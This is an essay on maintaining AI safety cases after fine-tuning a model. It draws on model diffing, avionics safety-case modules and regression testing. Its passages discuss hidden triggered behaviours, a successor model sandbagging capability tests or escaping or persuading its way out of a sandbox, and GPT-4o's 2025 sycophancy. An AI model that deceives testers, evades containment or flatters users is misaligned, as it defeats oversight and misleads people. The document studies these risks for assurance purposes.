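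*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports traces of this kind. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in similar ways on related and unrelated prompts. That similarity is encouraging for an assessor, who may not know which prompts would reveal a problem. But an average can easily hide a change that affects only a few texts, and fine-tuning on a dataset with many topics may leave a trace that is harder to read.

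### Crosscoders

A single direction may also mix several changes together. Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have activations at a layer, so each concept is spread over many activations and each activation contributes to many concepts. A crosscoder is a small additional network meant to separate these concepts. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), it learns one shared dictionary of features for both models. For each token, it describes both models' activations using a few features from the dictionary, then reconstructs each model's activations from that description.

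Every feature has two versions, one for rebuilding A's activations and one for rebuilding B's. If both are about equally strong, the models share the feature. If A's version has a strength of zero, the feature appears to be new in B. This gives researchers a list of candidate features to examine, which is much easier than examining billions of changed weights.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that many features that seemed to exist only in the chat version were artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained. The usual training method keeps descriptions short by adding an L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature, and this penalty causes two kinds of error.

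One is shrinkage. In a simplified case, suppose a concept has strength *a* in a model and the crosscoder gives it strength *u*. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty:

(*a* − *u*)² + λ*u*.

The best choice is *u* = *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Suppose λ is 0.5 and fine-tuning raised the concept's strength from 0.2 in A to 1 in B. The crosscoder then gives it a strength of 0 for A and 0.75 for B, so the concept looks new even though A already had it.

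The other error is to record one concept twice. A shared feature with strength 1 in each model adds 2λ to the penalty, and so do two separate features, one for A and one for B, so the penalty does not discourage the duplication. The researchers found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK nearly eliminated both problems. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active but doesn't penalize their strength, so recording a concept twice takes up a slot that another feature could have used. *Delta-Crosscoder*, which is designed for narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

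### Finding changes is easier than excluding them

For an assessor, a false "new" feature mostly wastes time. A missed change is more serious, because an impact analysis is meant to show that everything outside *I* stayed the same. In the boiler program, the engineer could show that no path led from `average` to `lock`. Model diffing can show that something changed in B, but failing to find other changes doesn't show that there were none. The developer can therefore use it to justify adding a claim to *I*, but would need other evidence to remove one.

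The comparison covers only the texts that researchers choose, so it would probably miss a behaviour like the one that appeared only when a request contained a certain marker. Looking only for new features will also miss old ones that fine-tuning has strengthened. This matters because the broad misalignment that narrow training can cause seems to use directions that already existed in the original model.

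Crosscoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. If a crosscoder reconstructs B's activations with an error of 10% and fine-tuning changed them by 2%, the whole effect of the fine-tuning could be in the unexplained part. Rare behaviours are especially easy to miss. If a harmful behaviour affects one token in 100,000, a crosscoder can fail to represent it and still reconstruct nearly everything well.

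### What diffing could add to B's case

C1, C2 and C3 are already in *I*, so B's developer has to test them again whatever the comparison shows. Diffing can still improve those tests. For example, if it reveals a strengthened feature for agreeing with angry customers, testers can write harmful requests in the voice of an angry customer.

Diffing may be even more useful for problems that the safety case doesn't mention. Finding a feature that becomes active when B promises refunds, for example, would answer the nuclear-style question about new kinds of harm. Diffing could also reveal a trait that B picked up from another model's output, which nobody could find by reading the dialogues. Testing might find these problems too, but only if somebody thought to look for them.

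The developer should compare A with the fine-tuned model first, and then the fine-tuned model with the 8-bit version. The conversion to 8-bit should add almost no new features, so any that appear in the second comparison deserve attention.

### Testing the tools with planted changes

When a developer's comparison finds nothing alarming, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the method detects real problems. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that fine-tuning introduced a serious hidden fault. If the method finds 90% of such faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.5%. If it finds only half of them, the chance is still about 2.6%.

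Researchers can estimate recall, the share of faults that a comparison finds, by planting faults. They would fine-tune many copies of A, give some of them a hidden fault, and ask a team that doesn't know which copies are faulty to find out what changed. If the team found all of 20 planted faults, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that recall on faults of that kind was at least 86%. To show recall of at least 95% with the same confidence, the team would have to find 59 out of 59. The trial also needs copies without a fault, to measure false alarms.

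The verification competition already tests its tools this way. One benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the standard search methods, and another consists entirely of problems with known answers. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero for "unknown". An assessor could score diffing methods similarly, with a heavy penalty for declaring a faulty model clean.

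Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, just as artificial changes were easier for Cai and Santelices's tool to find. The simplest way to plant a fault is narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually readable traces. A fair trial would mix the training examples for each fault into ordinary data like B's 20,000 dialogues and include some faults that appear only when triggered.

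## Keeping the parts of the safety case that still hold

Comparing the internals of A and B does not justify removing any claim about the model's behaviour from *I*. The developer can therefore keep a claim without new tests only if it depends on something outside the network, such as the sandbox. Avionics engineers had a similar problem when many programs began to share the same computers. They divided the safety case into parts and wrote down what each part needs from the others.

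### Modules and contracts

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) describes the method for integrated modular avionics, in which shared computers run many of an aircraft's functions. The operator can add, replace or move programs during the aircraft's life. A conventional safety case covers one fixed arrangement, so each change could require a new safety case, which would cancel much of the benefit of sharing computers.

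A safety case module is a part of the safety case with a stated interface. The interface lists the claims the module supports, the evidence and context it uses, and the claims it needs other modules to support. For example, the module for the software may depend on a claim that the input sensors are reliable. That claim is about hardware, so another module has to support it.

When one module supports a claim that another needs, engineers record the match in a contract and check that the two modules' contexts agree. In one of Kelly's examples, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10–20 °C and the other assumes 20–30 °C, so the combined argument would hold only at 20 °C.

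Each module is an argument that if its assumptions *R* are true, then its guarantee *G* is true. Other modules rely only on *G*. If engineers rewrite the software behind a module and can show again that *R* implies *G*, every argument that relied on *G* still holds. The change affects other modules only if the new version needs assumptions beyond *R* or guarantees less than *G*.

Kelly illustrates this with a safety case for two programs, here called navigation and radio. The safety case has one module for each program, a third for the interactions between them, and a top-level module for the whole system.

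| Change | Modules to revise |
|---|---|
| Engineers rewrite navigation, and it still meets its contracts | Navigation |
| Engineers rewrite navigation, and it now interacts with radio differently | Navigation and interactions, plus radio if the interactions module can no longer give it the same guarantee |
| Engineers change how the computer manages memory, so programs can affect each other in new ways | Interactions, probably both programs, and perhaps the top level |

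Changing a neural network's weights is most like changing the memory management, because all of the model's behaviour depends on them.

Kelly also advises engineers on writing contracts that stay valid after changes. A module should cover as wide a range of conditions as it can, like a power adaptor that works anywhere from 110 to 250 volts. It should require only the minimum it needs from other modules. The contract should specify a result instead of the means of achieving it. A contract for C4 should therefore state that the tools cannot reach the outside network, without naming a particular firewall, so that the developer can replace the firewall later.

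In a larger example with 14 modules, Kelly estimated that modifying one program would require updating only one module, provided that module kept its interface. This was an exercise on paper, so it shows how much work the method could save if the contracts hold, but not how often they do.

### A trial on a mission computer

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, the consortium that Fenn and colleagues represented, tried the method on a real project. The UK Ministry of Defence funded it to write a modular safety case for an aircraft's mission computer software while the project team wrote a conventional one. Writing both kept the risk to the project low, because the team could switch to the modular version later if the method proved mature enough.

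The group's process starts with a list of likely changes, such as new requirements or obsolete hardware. Engineers then choose module boundaries that should keep those changes from spreading. For each piece of software, they record what it guarantees and what it depends on, and match each dependency to a guarantee from another piece. That guarantee usually has dependencies of its own, so the matches form a chain.

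In the trial, when a module referred directly to a claim in another module, any change to that claim meant editing both modules. Putting a contract between them solved this, because engineers could update the contract and leave the first module unchanged. The argument also became hard to follow as the number of modules grew, so the group restricted which modules could refer to which.

Fenn and colleagues concluded that the approach was feasible for this kind of computer. Their trial covered only software, and they built a modular safety case but did not use it to re-certify a changed system, so they reported no measured savings. The engineers identified dependencies by hand. They considered this adequate for the level of assurance this system needed, but thought a higher-risk system would need a more formal method. This manual step seems to be the weakest point of the process. If engineers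 miss a dependency, as the Ericsson developers missed classes, the contract will look intact after a change that breaks it.

In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat applied the group's process to a system that estimates the fuel level in Scania trucks. They found that the process lacked detailed guidance on tracing a change through the safety case. One of their remedies is to label each piece of evidence with the versions of everything used to produce it. Software can then find evidence that depends, directly or indirectly, on an old version. For example, an endurance test on a component may supply a failure rate to one analysis, whose results are used in another. If the component changes, the test and both analyses are out of date.

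The test report for C2 would list the hash of model A's weights, and the software would flag the report as soon as B replaced A. An expert would still have to decide whether the flagged evidence holds. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) extends contracts to systems in use by recording thresholds for selected safety requirements and comparing them with operating data. The thesis describes its finding that contracts help with maintenance as preliminary.

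### Why the contracts can hold in an aircraft

Dividing a safety case into modules is useful only if the system has matching divisions. Kelly notes that engineers can argue for the safety of modules separately only to the extent that the system keeps them independent. In avionics, partitioning provides this independence by stopping programs on a shared computer from interfering with each other's memory and processing time.

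A hardware unit blocks any program from writing outside its own area of memory, and the operating system gives each program time on a fixed schedule. Suppose the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds, with the first 40 for navigation and the next 20 for radio. If a fault puts navigation into an endless loop, the operating system interrupts it at 40 milliseconds and radio starts on time. An engineer who rewrites navigation therefore doesn't have to check whether it could delay radio.

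In a 2013 conference paper, *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software*, Rayrole, Faura and Gatti of the avionics company Thales explain that partitioning already lets a supplier modify one program without affecting the certification of the others on the same computer. They propose extending this to a small piece of code inside a program. In their example, the company that assembles the system supplies its own rule, which a program uses to decide which of an aircraft's computers to switch off when part of the power supply fails.

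A special compiler calculates the longest time the rule could take to run. The programming language prevents the rule from accessing memory outside its own variables. When the program starts, software called a container checks that the rule fits its allotted time and memory, and reports an error if it doesn't.

None of this shows that the rule is good. During flight, the sample rule switches off every computer with a criticality below 5. If somebody typed "above 5" by mistake, the code would still finish on time and stay within its own memory, but it would switch off the most important computers.

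Kelly takes a related distinction between unintended and intended interactions from a European railway standard. Engineers can argue once and for all that partitioning prevents unintended interactions, such as one program overwriting another's memory. But partitioning cannot stop a navigation program from sending the wrong position to another program that relies on it, so engineers have to examine intended interactions like this for each combination of programs.

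### Acceptance in stages

DO-297, a 2005 guidance document for integrated modular avionics, bases an approval procedure on this independence. The applicant can obtain acceptance for the shared computing platform, then each program, then the combined system, and finally its installation in the aircraft. Changing an accepted part and reusing it elsewhere are separate tasks.

The platform's supplier has to document what the platform provides and the limits programs must stay within. If a program changes, its developer repeats the affected integration tests and shows that the new version stays within those limits, but the evidence for the platform still holds. Even after a part is accepted, the installed system needs its own approval before it can fly.

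ARINC 651, an older avionics document, similarly divided the work into checking the general environment, checking each function and checking the combination. Checking the combination is necessary even with perfect partitioning, because the functions are meant to interact.

### Transfer assurance for learned systems

Researchers at the University of York have tried to bring this kind of partial reassessment to machine learning. Retraining a model normally requires a completely new assessment, and *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) aims to make the effort proportionate to the change. The term "transfer assurance" comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep many of a trained network's layers fixed, or "frozen", and train the others on new data.

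Their proposal has three stages:

1. **Initial development.** The developers write a full safety case using AMLAS, an existing York method that covers safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They then look for assumptions that could stop being true and build monitors for them. If they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for instance, a monitor should detect when somebody else is speaking.
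2. **Change analysis.** A monitor raises an alert, or the developers decide that they want to improve the model. People then judge how this affects the safety case. They may be able to avoid retraining by restricting where the system operates. If they do retrain, they choose a method that will limit the amount of evidence they have to replace.
3. **Redevelopment.** The developers retrain the model, repeat only some of the AMLAS activities, and update the monitors. If they add a new subclass of object, they have to justify the new data and labels, but new assurance work on the old data and the frozen parts of the model "may be unnecessary".

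Developers normally choose a retraining method for its cost and performance, so choosing one with the safety case in mind is a good idea. Keeping the evidence about old data also seems sound. If somebody has checked the labels on 100,000 images, retraining the network does not make those labels wrong.

But Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn incrementally. The redevelopment stage, where most of the savings would come from, is therefore more a plan than a method.

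### Frozen layers are not partitions

The old network calculates *g*(*h*(*x*)), where *h* is the frozen layers and *g* is the layers after them. Retraining changes *g* to *g*′, so the new network calculates *g*′(*h*(*x*)). What tests established about *h*(*x*) still holds, but the safety claims are about the final output, which now comes from *g*′.

Suppose the frozen layers of a car's vision system output 2 when a pedestrian is ahead and 0.5 when the road is clear. The final layer subtracts 1, and the car brakes if the result is positive. Retraining changes the 1 to 2.5. The frozen layers still output 2 for a pedestrian, as they did in the tests, but the result is now -0.5, so the car doesn't brake.

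Freezing the later layers doesn't help either. If retraining changes the earlier layers so that a pedestrian produces 0.9, the unchanged final layer still subtracts 1, the result is negative, and the car doesn't brake. In avionics terms, every connection between layers is an intended interaction, and partitioning doesn't protect against a wrong value that arrives through one.

Even if B's developer had frozen all of A's weights and trained only an adapter, B could still have lost A's refusals, because the adapter can influence every answer. But freezing would let the developer recover A's weights exactly by removing the adapter.

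The developer could also send support customers to the model with the adapter and everybody else to the unmodified A. The old evidence would then remain valid for A's users, as long as the routing worked. This is a real boundary because it separates two whole models. Routing can fail, as it did at Anthropic, so engineers would need to test the routing software, which they can do in the usual way.

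### Safety cases that update automatically

Other research tries to reduce the effort of maintaining safety cases through automation. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes storing each safety claim as a machine-readable record with a measured value, its context, and a hash of the tested file. The records form a graph. When a file changes, the software uses the graph to find everything that depends on it and repeats only those checks. It reuses stored results for the rest and blocks any release that breaks the safety policy.

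Sometimes the software calculates a new value instead of repeating a test. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and the developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The new accuracy is

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 92%.

This works because the accuracy of a merged collection is a weighted average. Other rules are less reliable. Zhao suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, a conservative rule might give the pair the lower score. But if the models make their mistakes on different inputs, they are both right on only 40% of inputs and disagree on the other 60%. The pair could then score as low as 0.4, depending on how the system settles disagreements.

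No rule of this kind can calculate B's rate of harmful compliance from A's rate and the 20,000 dialogues. Zhao accepts that training can create risks, such as a model memorising its data, that need new measurements. In B's graph, C1, C2 and C3 would all depend on the weights, so the software would repeat the checks for all three and reuse only those for C4. Zhao expects most changes to be local, but the evidence so far is a prototype and one illustrative chatbot.

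Lee and colleagues describe a related proposal by Cârlan and colleagues for dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The proposal links claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and partly automates the revision of the safety case when the system changes. Lee and colleagues include such indicators in their own template for updates, which requires the developer to compare the new version with the old, follow a formal change procedure, keep the indicators within preset limits, and record who approved the revised safety case.

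They also point out that companies often build products on a model that somebody else runs. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the company loses its approved baseline and nobody starts an impact analysis. An automated safety case can't fix this unless the supplier reports its changes or lets customers stay on a fixed version.

Live measurements are better at catching common failures than rare ones. In Zhao's chatbot example, the rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%, and the system automatically returns to an earlier version. A change in C2 would be much harder to detect. Among 1,000 harmful requests, a rate of 0.3% produces three harmful answers on average, and 0.5% produces five. Even at 0.3%, the chance of seeing five or more is about 18%. Monitoring also finds a problem only after it has reached users, so it can only supplement the tests before release.

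### Boundaries outside the network

The software around a model can have contracts, as avionics software does. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems, including one for a machine-learning component surrounded by monitors. The monitors guard against problems with the environment and with the component's health and behaviour. Part of the safety argument then concerns the monitors instead of the learned component.

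Their templates also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. These are useful for finding the assumptions for a contract. For C4, one defeater is that A may never have tried hard to get out.

A's safety case could have these modules:

| Module | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | C1 and C2 | The weights, number format, inference code and system prompt are the ones the testers used, and users send similar requests |
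| Filter | C3 | Every answer goes through the filter, and harmful answers resemble those in the tests |
| Sandbox | C4 | The tools and permissions are the same, and nothing inside can exploit a flaw that the testers missed |
| Whole system | At most 15 in 100,000 harmful requests end with a harmful answer reaching the user | C2 and C3 |

The filter and the sandbox rely on assumptions about the model, even though neither contains any of its weights. Keeping the same filter and sandbox is therefore not enough to keep C3 and C4.

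### Reviewing A's four claims for B

**C4, the sandbox.** The developer can keep this claim. B has the same tools and permissions as A, and engineers can trace the sandbox's code to confirm that the new inference code doesn't open another route to the network. They also need a reason to believe that B is no better than A at finding flaws in software. Training on customer-support dialogues is very unlikely to improve that skill, and a short test could support the assumption. If both points hold, the original sandbox tests still apply to B.

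The developer can keep some of the evidence for **C3, the filter**. Engineers first confirm that the new inference code still passes every complete answer through the filter. The evidence that the filter blocks answers it recognises as harmful also stands, but the developer needs to check whether the filter still recognises harmful answers in B's support-agent style.

To confirm C3 with 95% confidence, testers could check that the filter blocks 59 out of 59 of B's harmful answers, the same figure as for the planted faults. If B gives harmful answers to only 0.2% of harmful requests, they would need about 29,500 requests to collect 59. Even a filter that catches 97% of harmful answers would pass this minimal test only about 17% of the time, so testers should collect more answers and allow for a few misses. They could save time by rewriting A's old harmful answers in B's style, but these may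 differ from what B would write.

If the filter catches only 90% of B's harmful answers, the limit for the whole system doubles from 15 to 30 in 100,000, even if B meets C2.

**C2, harmful compliance.** The developer has to reopen this claim because its evidence comes from tests of A's behaviour. The developer can keep the test design, including how testers choose requests and judge answers. If B passes, the new results replace the old ones and the claim's contract with the rest of the safety case still holds.

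Suppose instead that B's rate is 0.4%. With a filter that catches 95%, up to 20 in 100,000 harmful requests would succeed. The developer could retrain B, or improve the filter until it catches 96.25%, which would bring the figure back to 15. The assessor could reasonably accept the better filter if C2 was in the safety case only to support the limit for the whole system, but not if the assessor also wanted the model to be safe when the filter fails.

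The developer also has to reopen C1, the claim about the dangerous task, because the original testers may have mistaken A's refusals for a lack of ability. If fine-tuning weakened those refusals, B could give help that A was able to give but refused. This could happen even though the support dialogues probably don't teach B anything about the task and rounding its weights is unlikely to add knowledge.

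The amount of new testing should depend on how A's testers worked. If they only asked A for help, their results provide little evidence about B. If they also fine-tuned copies of A to be as helpful as possible with the task, and even those copies failed, the evidence covers a range of models close to A, just as Kelly's power adaptor covers a range of voltages. B is probably inside that range, so a smaller confirmatory test might be enough.

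### When a more capable successor reopens C4

Suppose the developer later builds a much more capable model and puts it in the same sandbox. Before A was approved, security specialists spent two weeks attacking the sandbox and found no way out. This was good evidence that the sandbox would contain A and B, which are worse than the specialists at finding software flaws, but it is much weaker evidence that the sandbox would contain a model that is better at this than the specialists.

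An impact analysis of the sandbox's code would miss this because the code and the identifier for C4 are the same. The change is in what the sandbox has to contain, much like Ariane 5's new trajectory.

C4 could also remain true but become less useful. The sandbox keeps the model's tools off the outside network, but the model's answers are supposed to reach people. A more persuasive model might get someone to take actions outside the sandbox that its tools cannot. Because this interaction is intended, a stronger sandbox would not address the risk, and the safety case needs a separate argument for it.

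The contract for C4 should therefore include a condition about the model that testers can measure, such as a maximum score on a stated set of security tasks. (Some frontier developers put comparable conditions in their risk reports.) If the successor scores below the maximum, the developer can keep C4. If it scores above, C4 goes back into *I*, and stronger attackers have to test the sandbox again. The condition also has to allow for a successor that scores below its true ability, because the low score would keep C4 out of *I* when it should be in.

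## Choosing which tests to repeat

C1, C2 and C3 need new evidence for B, so the developer must decide which of A's tests to repeat. Software engineers call this regression test selection, and since the 1990s they have had a precise account of when it is safe to leave a test out.

### When it is safe to skip a test

Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, call a selection method safe if it picks every old test whose output differs between the old program and the new one. If the change introduced a fault that the old tests can detect, a safe method will pick a test that reveals it. No algorithm can find exactly the tests whose output differs in every case, so a method can instead pick every test that runs new or changed code, or that used to run code the engineers have since deleted. This larger set is easier to identify.

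The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The old program gave the correct output on every test.
- Engineers can tell which tests are obsolete because the new version is supposed to behave differently.
- Nothing that could influence the output has changed since the old test run, except the code.

The last assumption rules out random behaviour as well as new hardware. Rothermel and Harrold's example is a program moved to a computer with less memory, where a test can fail without running any changed code. Ariane 5 also violated this assumption, and a method that looked only at the code would have selected almost no tests for its reused software.

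Suppose the boiler program has ten tests, and the engineer has recorded which functions each one runs:

| Test | Functions it runs |
|---|---|
| 1. The heater comes on at 59 °C | `average`, `heat` |
| 2. The heater goes off at 66 °C | `average`, `heat` |
| 3. The heater stays on at 62 °C while the water warms up | `average`, `heat` |
| 4. The power stays on at 89 °C | `average`, `cutoff` |
| 5. The power goes off within two seconds of the water passing 90 °C | `average`, `cutoff`, `alarm` |
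| 6. The buzzer sounds after the power goes off | `average`, `cutoff`, `alarm` |
| 7. The display keeps updating while the buzzer sounds | `average`, `cutoff`, `alarm`, `display` |
| 8. The display shows 45 °C correctly | `average`, `display` |
| 9. The lock disables the buttons | `lock` |
| 10. The buttons work again after unlocking | `lock` |

The engineer changes `alarm` so that it plays ten beeps instead of one long tone. Tests 5, 6 and 7 run `alarm`, so the safe selection is those three. Tests 5 and 6 pass, but test 7 fails because the new code waits for each beep to finish and the display freezes while it waits. The other seven tests run the same instructions on the same inputs as before, so they must give the same results.

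Some methods save more time by picking only enough tests to run each changed part once. Here they could pick test 6 alone, which would miss the frozen display. The saving also depends on which function changes. If the engineer had edited `average`, the safe selection would have included eight of the ten tests.

Rothermel and Harrold automate the selection in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*. Their algorithm steps through the old and new programs together from the first statement. Wherever the next statement differs, it selects every test that took that path in the old program.

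### Savings in industry

Software companies often skip tests that a safe method would keep. Facebook trained a system on past code changes and test results to predict which tests a new change might break. It ran about a third of the tests that depended on the modified code and caught more than 99.9% of regressions before other engineers could see them.

*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at T-Technologies, whose largest code repositories can receive 100 changes a day. On one key project, an older method that used records of which code each test runs would typically select 40–50% of the tests. The learned system selects 15%, cuts testing time by a factor of 5.9, and catches over 95% of test failures.

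Missing one failure in twenty may be acceptable for a mobile app if a later test run will probably catch the missed failure, but it is harder to accept when the selected tests are the evidence for an approval.

Learning from past failures is also difficult because many are "flaky", meaning the same test on the same code sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) found that over 90% of 1,065 test failures in JabRef, a reference manager, were flaky. They trained their own system on which tests developers had edited together with which code. On three large projects, including one at BMW, it found failures nearly as well as systems trained on past failures.

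### When engineers repeat everything

Repeating only some of the tests is worthwhile only if choosing them takes less work than running the ones left out. In regulated industries, engineers must also use the impact analysis to justify each omission. If they can't justify any, they have to repeat every test.

In avionics, a new compiler can alter every instruction in a program, in which case every test runs changed code. A new processor doesn't change the source code but breaks the assumption that nothing else has changed, which is presumably why the FAA's guide calls for at least a minimal set of integration tests. A nuclear operator that replaces an analogue shutdown system with a digital one has no old software tests to select from, so it has to test the whole system. In the car with the sliding door, removing the backup switch may mean retesting the entire controller to a stricter standard.

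### New weights affect every test

Replacing a model's weights is most like changing the compiler. Every prompt passes through the changed weights, so a safe selection includes every test, just as it would if all ten boiler tests ran `average`.

The other assumptions fail too. A did not give the correct output on every test, since C2 allows it a few harmful answers. B is supposed to answer differently, so testers can't treat a changed answer as an error and need some other way to judge it. Identical conditions are also hard to arrange. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, point out that language models don't give exactly reproducible results even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so testers have to run many prompts more than once and analyze the results statistically.

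In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for ways to predict negative flips, questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Their main comparison covered five updates to small open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on six benchmarks.

The old model's confidence was some help in predicting which multiple-choice questions would flip. When a question that flipped was paired with one that didn't, the old model had been less confident about the flipped one in 74–84% of pairs on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the figure was 44–64%, but this is a rough estimate because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips.

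Other signals, such as the new model's confidence or how much its probabilities had shifted, worked better in some cases. But the developer has to run the new model on a question to get them, so they can't be used to skip the test itself, only the marking of the answer.

### Better on average, worse in places

The main reason to repeat the full set is that an update can raise the average score and still make the model worse at some tasks. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 on 500 software problems. Sonnet, the old model in the comparison, solved 71.4% of them and Opus solved 76.8%. But when the problems were divided into 52 groups, each containing problems on which Sonnet behaved similarly, Opus did worse than Sonnet in seven groups. Some of the seven may be noise, because the groups had only 5 to 16 problems each and one extra failure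 counted as worse.

Muse and colleagues also tried to find the worsened groups without running every problem. They ran a few problems from each group on the new model and used the results to decide which groups to test first. This worked better than a random order, and for this update it worked best with four problems per group. But four problems from each of 52 groups is 208 problems, or 42% of the full set, before the prioritised testing starts.

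Other studies have found regressions after routine updates. *Alteron* (2026) tested a text classifier through three successive updates, including retraining and distilling it into another version. Of 81 comparisons of how the versions handled altered inputs, 16 showed a regression, and 11 of those were serious enough to block a release.

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared models that write Python code on correctness, code quality and speed. Fine-tuning on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%. Merging a coding model with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, reduced correctness by up to 18%. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at importing the libraries its code needed. These models are all obsolete, but the last result shows that a much better model can be worse at something simple.

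### Running everything in a useful order

Repeating the full set of tests is easier for a language model than for an aircraft, because a computer can send many of the test prompts and mark the answers automatically. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running all of it whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the main document collection changes. The checks test for problems such as weaker refusals or leaked private data, and don't require identical text.

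The developer can still choose the order of the tests. B's testers could start with harmful requests written like customer-support messages, since these are closest to the training data, and with requests that A has failed before. They should first rerun those failed requests on A a few times, because a failure that happened once by chance is a poor guide to where B might fail.

Suppose A gives harmful answers to 0.2% of these priority requests and fine-tuning has raised B's rate to 3%. If the testers stop whenever the first 200 answers include three or more harmful ones, they will catch the problem 94% of the time. If B's rate were still 0.2%, they would stop less than 1% of the time. Stopping early lets the developer fix B before running the rest of the tests.

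If B passes this stage, the testers still have to run the remaining tests. The model trained on insecure code gave its most alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, so testers can't skip tests far from the training data.

Some tests are expensive even for a language model, such as those for C1 that need specialists to judge whether an answer would help with the dangerous task. The developer may have to run fewer of these. That can be reasonable, but the developer should then state in the safety case that it chose the tests by judging risk, without the guarantee that a safe selection provides.

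### Changes outside the weights

Selecting tests still works for ordinary software around the model. If the developer updates only the filter, testers can send A's stored answers through the new filter without rerunning A.

Chawla and Koul apply this idea to tools. Their system, Chronicle, records what the model and its tools did during an incident, then replays the recording with new code for one part. In one incident, a customer asked for a trade worth about $1,000, but the tool sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The replay test sends the model's recorded instruction to the new version of the tool and checks whether the tool blocks the sale.

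They tried this on six incidents, using simulated models. The tests failed with the old tools and passed with the repaired ones every time, and the whole set ran in 3.6 milliseconds. They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, and the tests caught every alteration that let the original unsafe action through. However, each recording covers only one input, and a recording of A shows the request A sent to the tool, while B might send a different one.

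The system prompt is stored separately from the weights, but its effects are harder to isolate because it influences every answer. Muse and colleagues tested a prompt edit that mainly reworded how a coding agent should submit its finished work. The share of problems solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 of 52 groups got worse. A change to the system prompt therefore calls for repeating the full set of tests too.

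### Behaviour that the old tests don't cover

Even the full set contains only tests written for the old version. Rothermel and Harrold treat writing new tests as a separate step from selecting old ones. In ordinary software, a coverage tool helps engineers see where new tests are needed by listing any added function that no test runs. Fine-tuning leaves the structure of the model's files unchanged, so such a tool would not show that B has learned to promise refunds, and A's tests may contain no question about refunds.

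Even a safe selection can therefore miss a new fault of a kind that nobody has tested for, because it guarantees only to find every fault that the old tests could find.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the next update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

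The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

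Before release, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Automated tests of abilities such as maths and coding, and of chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems.
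- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

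Repeating more of the old tests wouldn't have helped, because the set didn't include the tests OpenAI needed. The user trial had a different weakness, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which answers people preferred, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in such a trial.

The case is also a warning against approving changes one at a time, because each part of the update had passed its own test and the problem seems to have come from combining them. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, but it has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

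OpenAI made or promised these changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who had agreed to give feedback.
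- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

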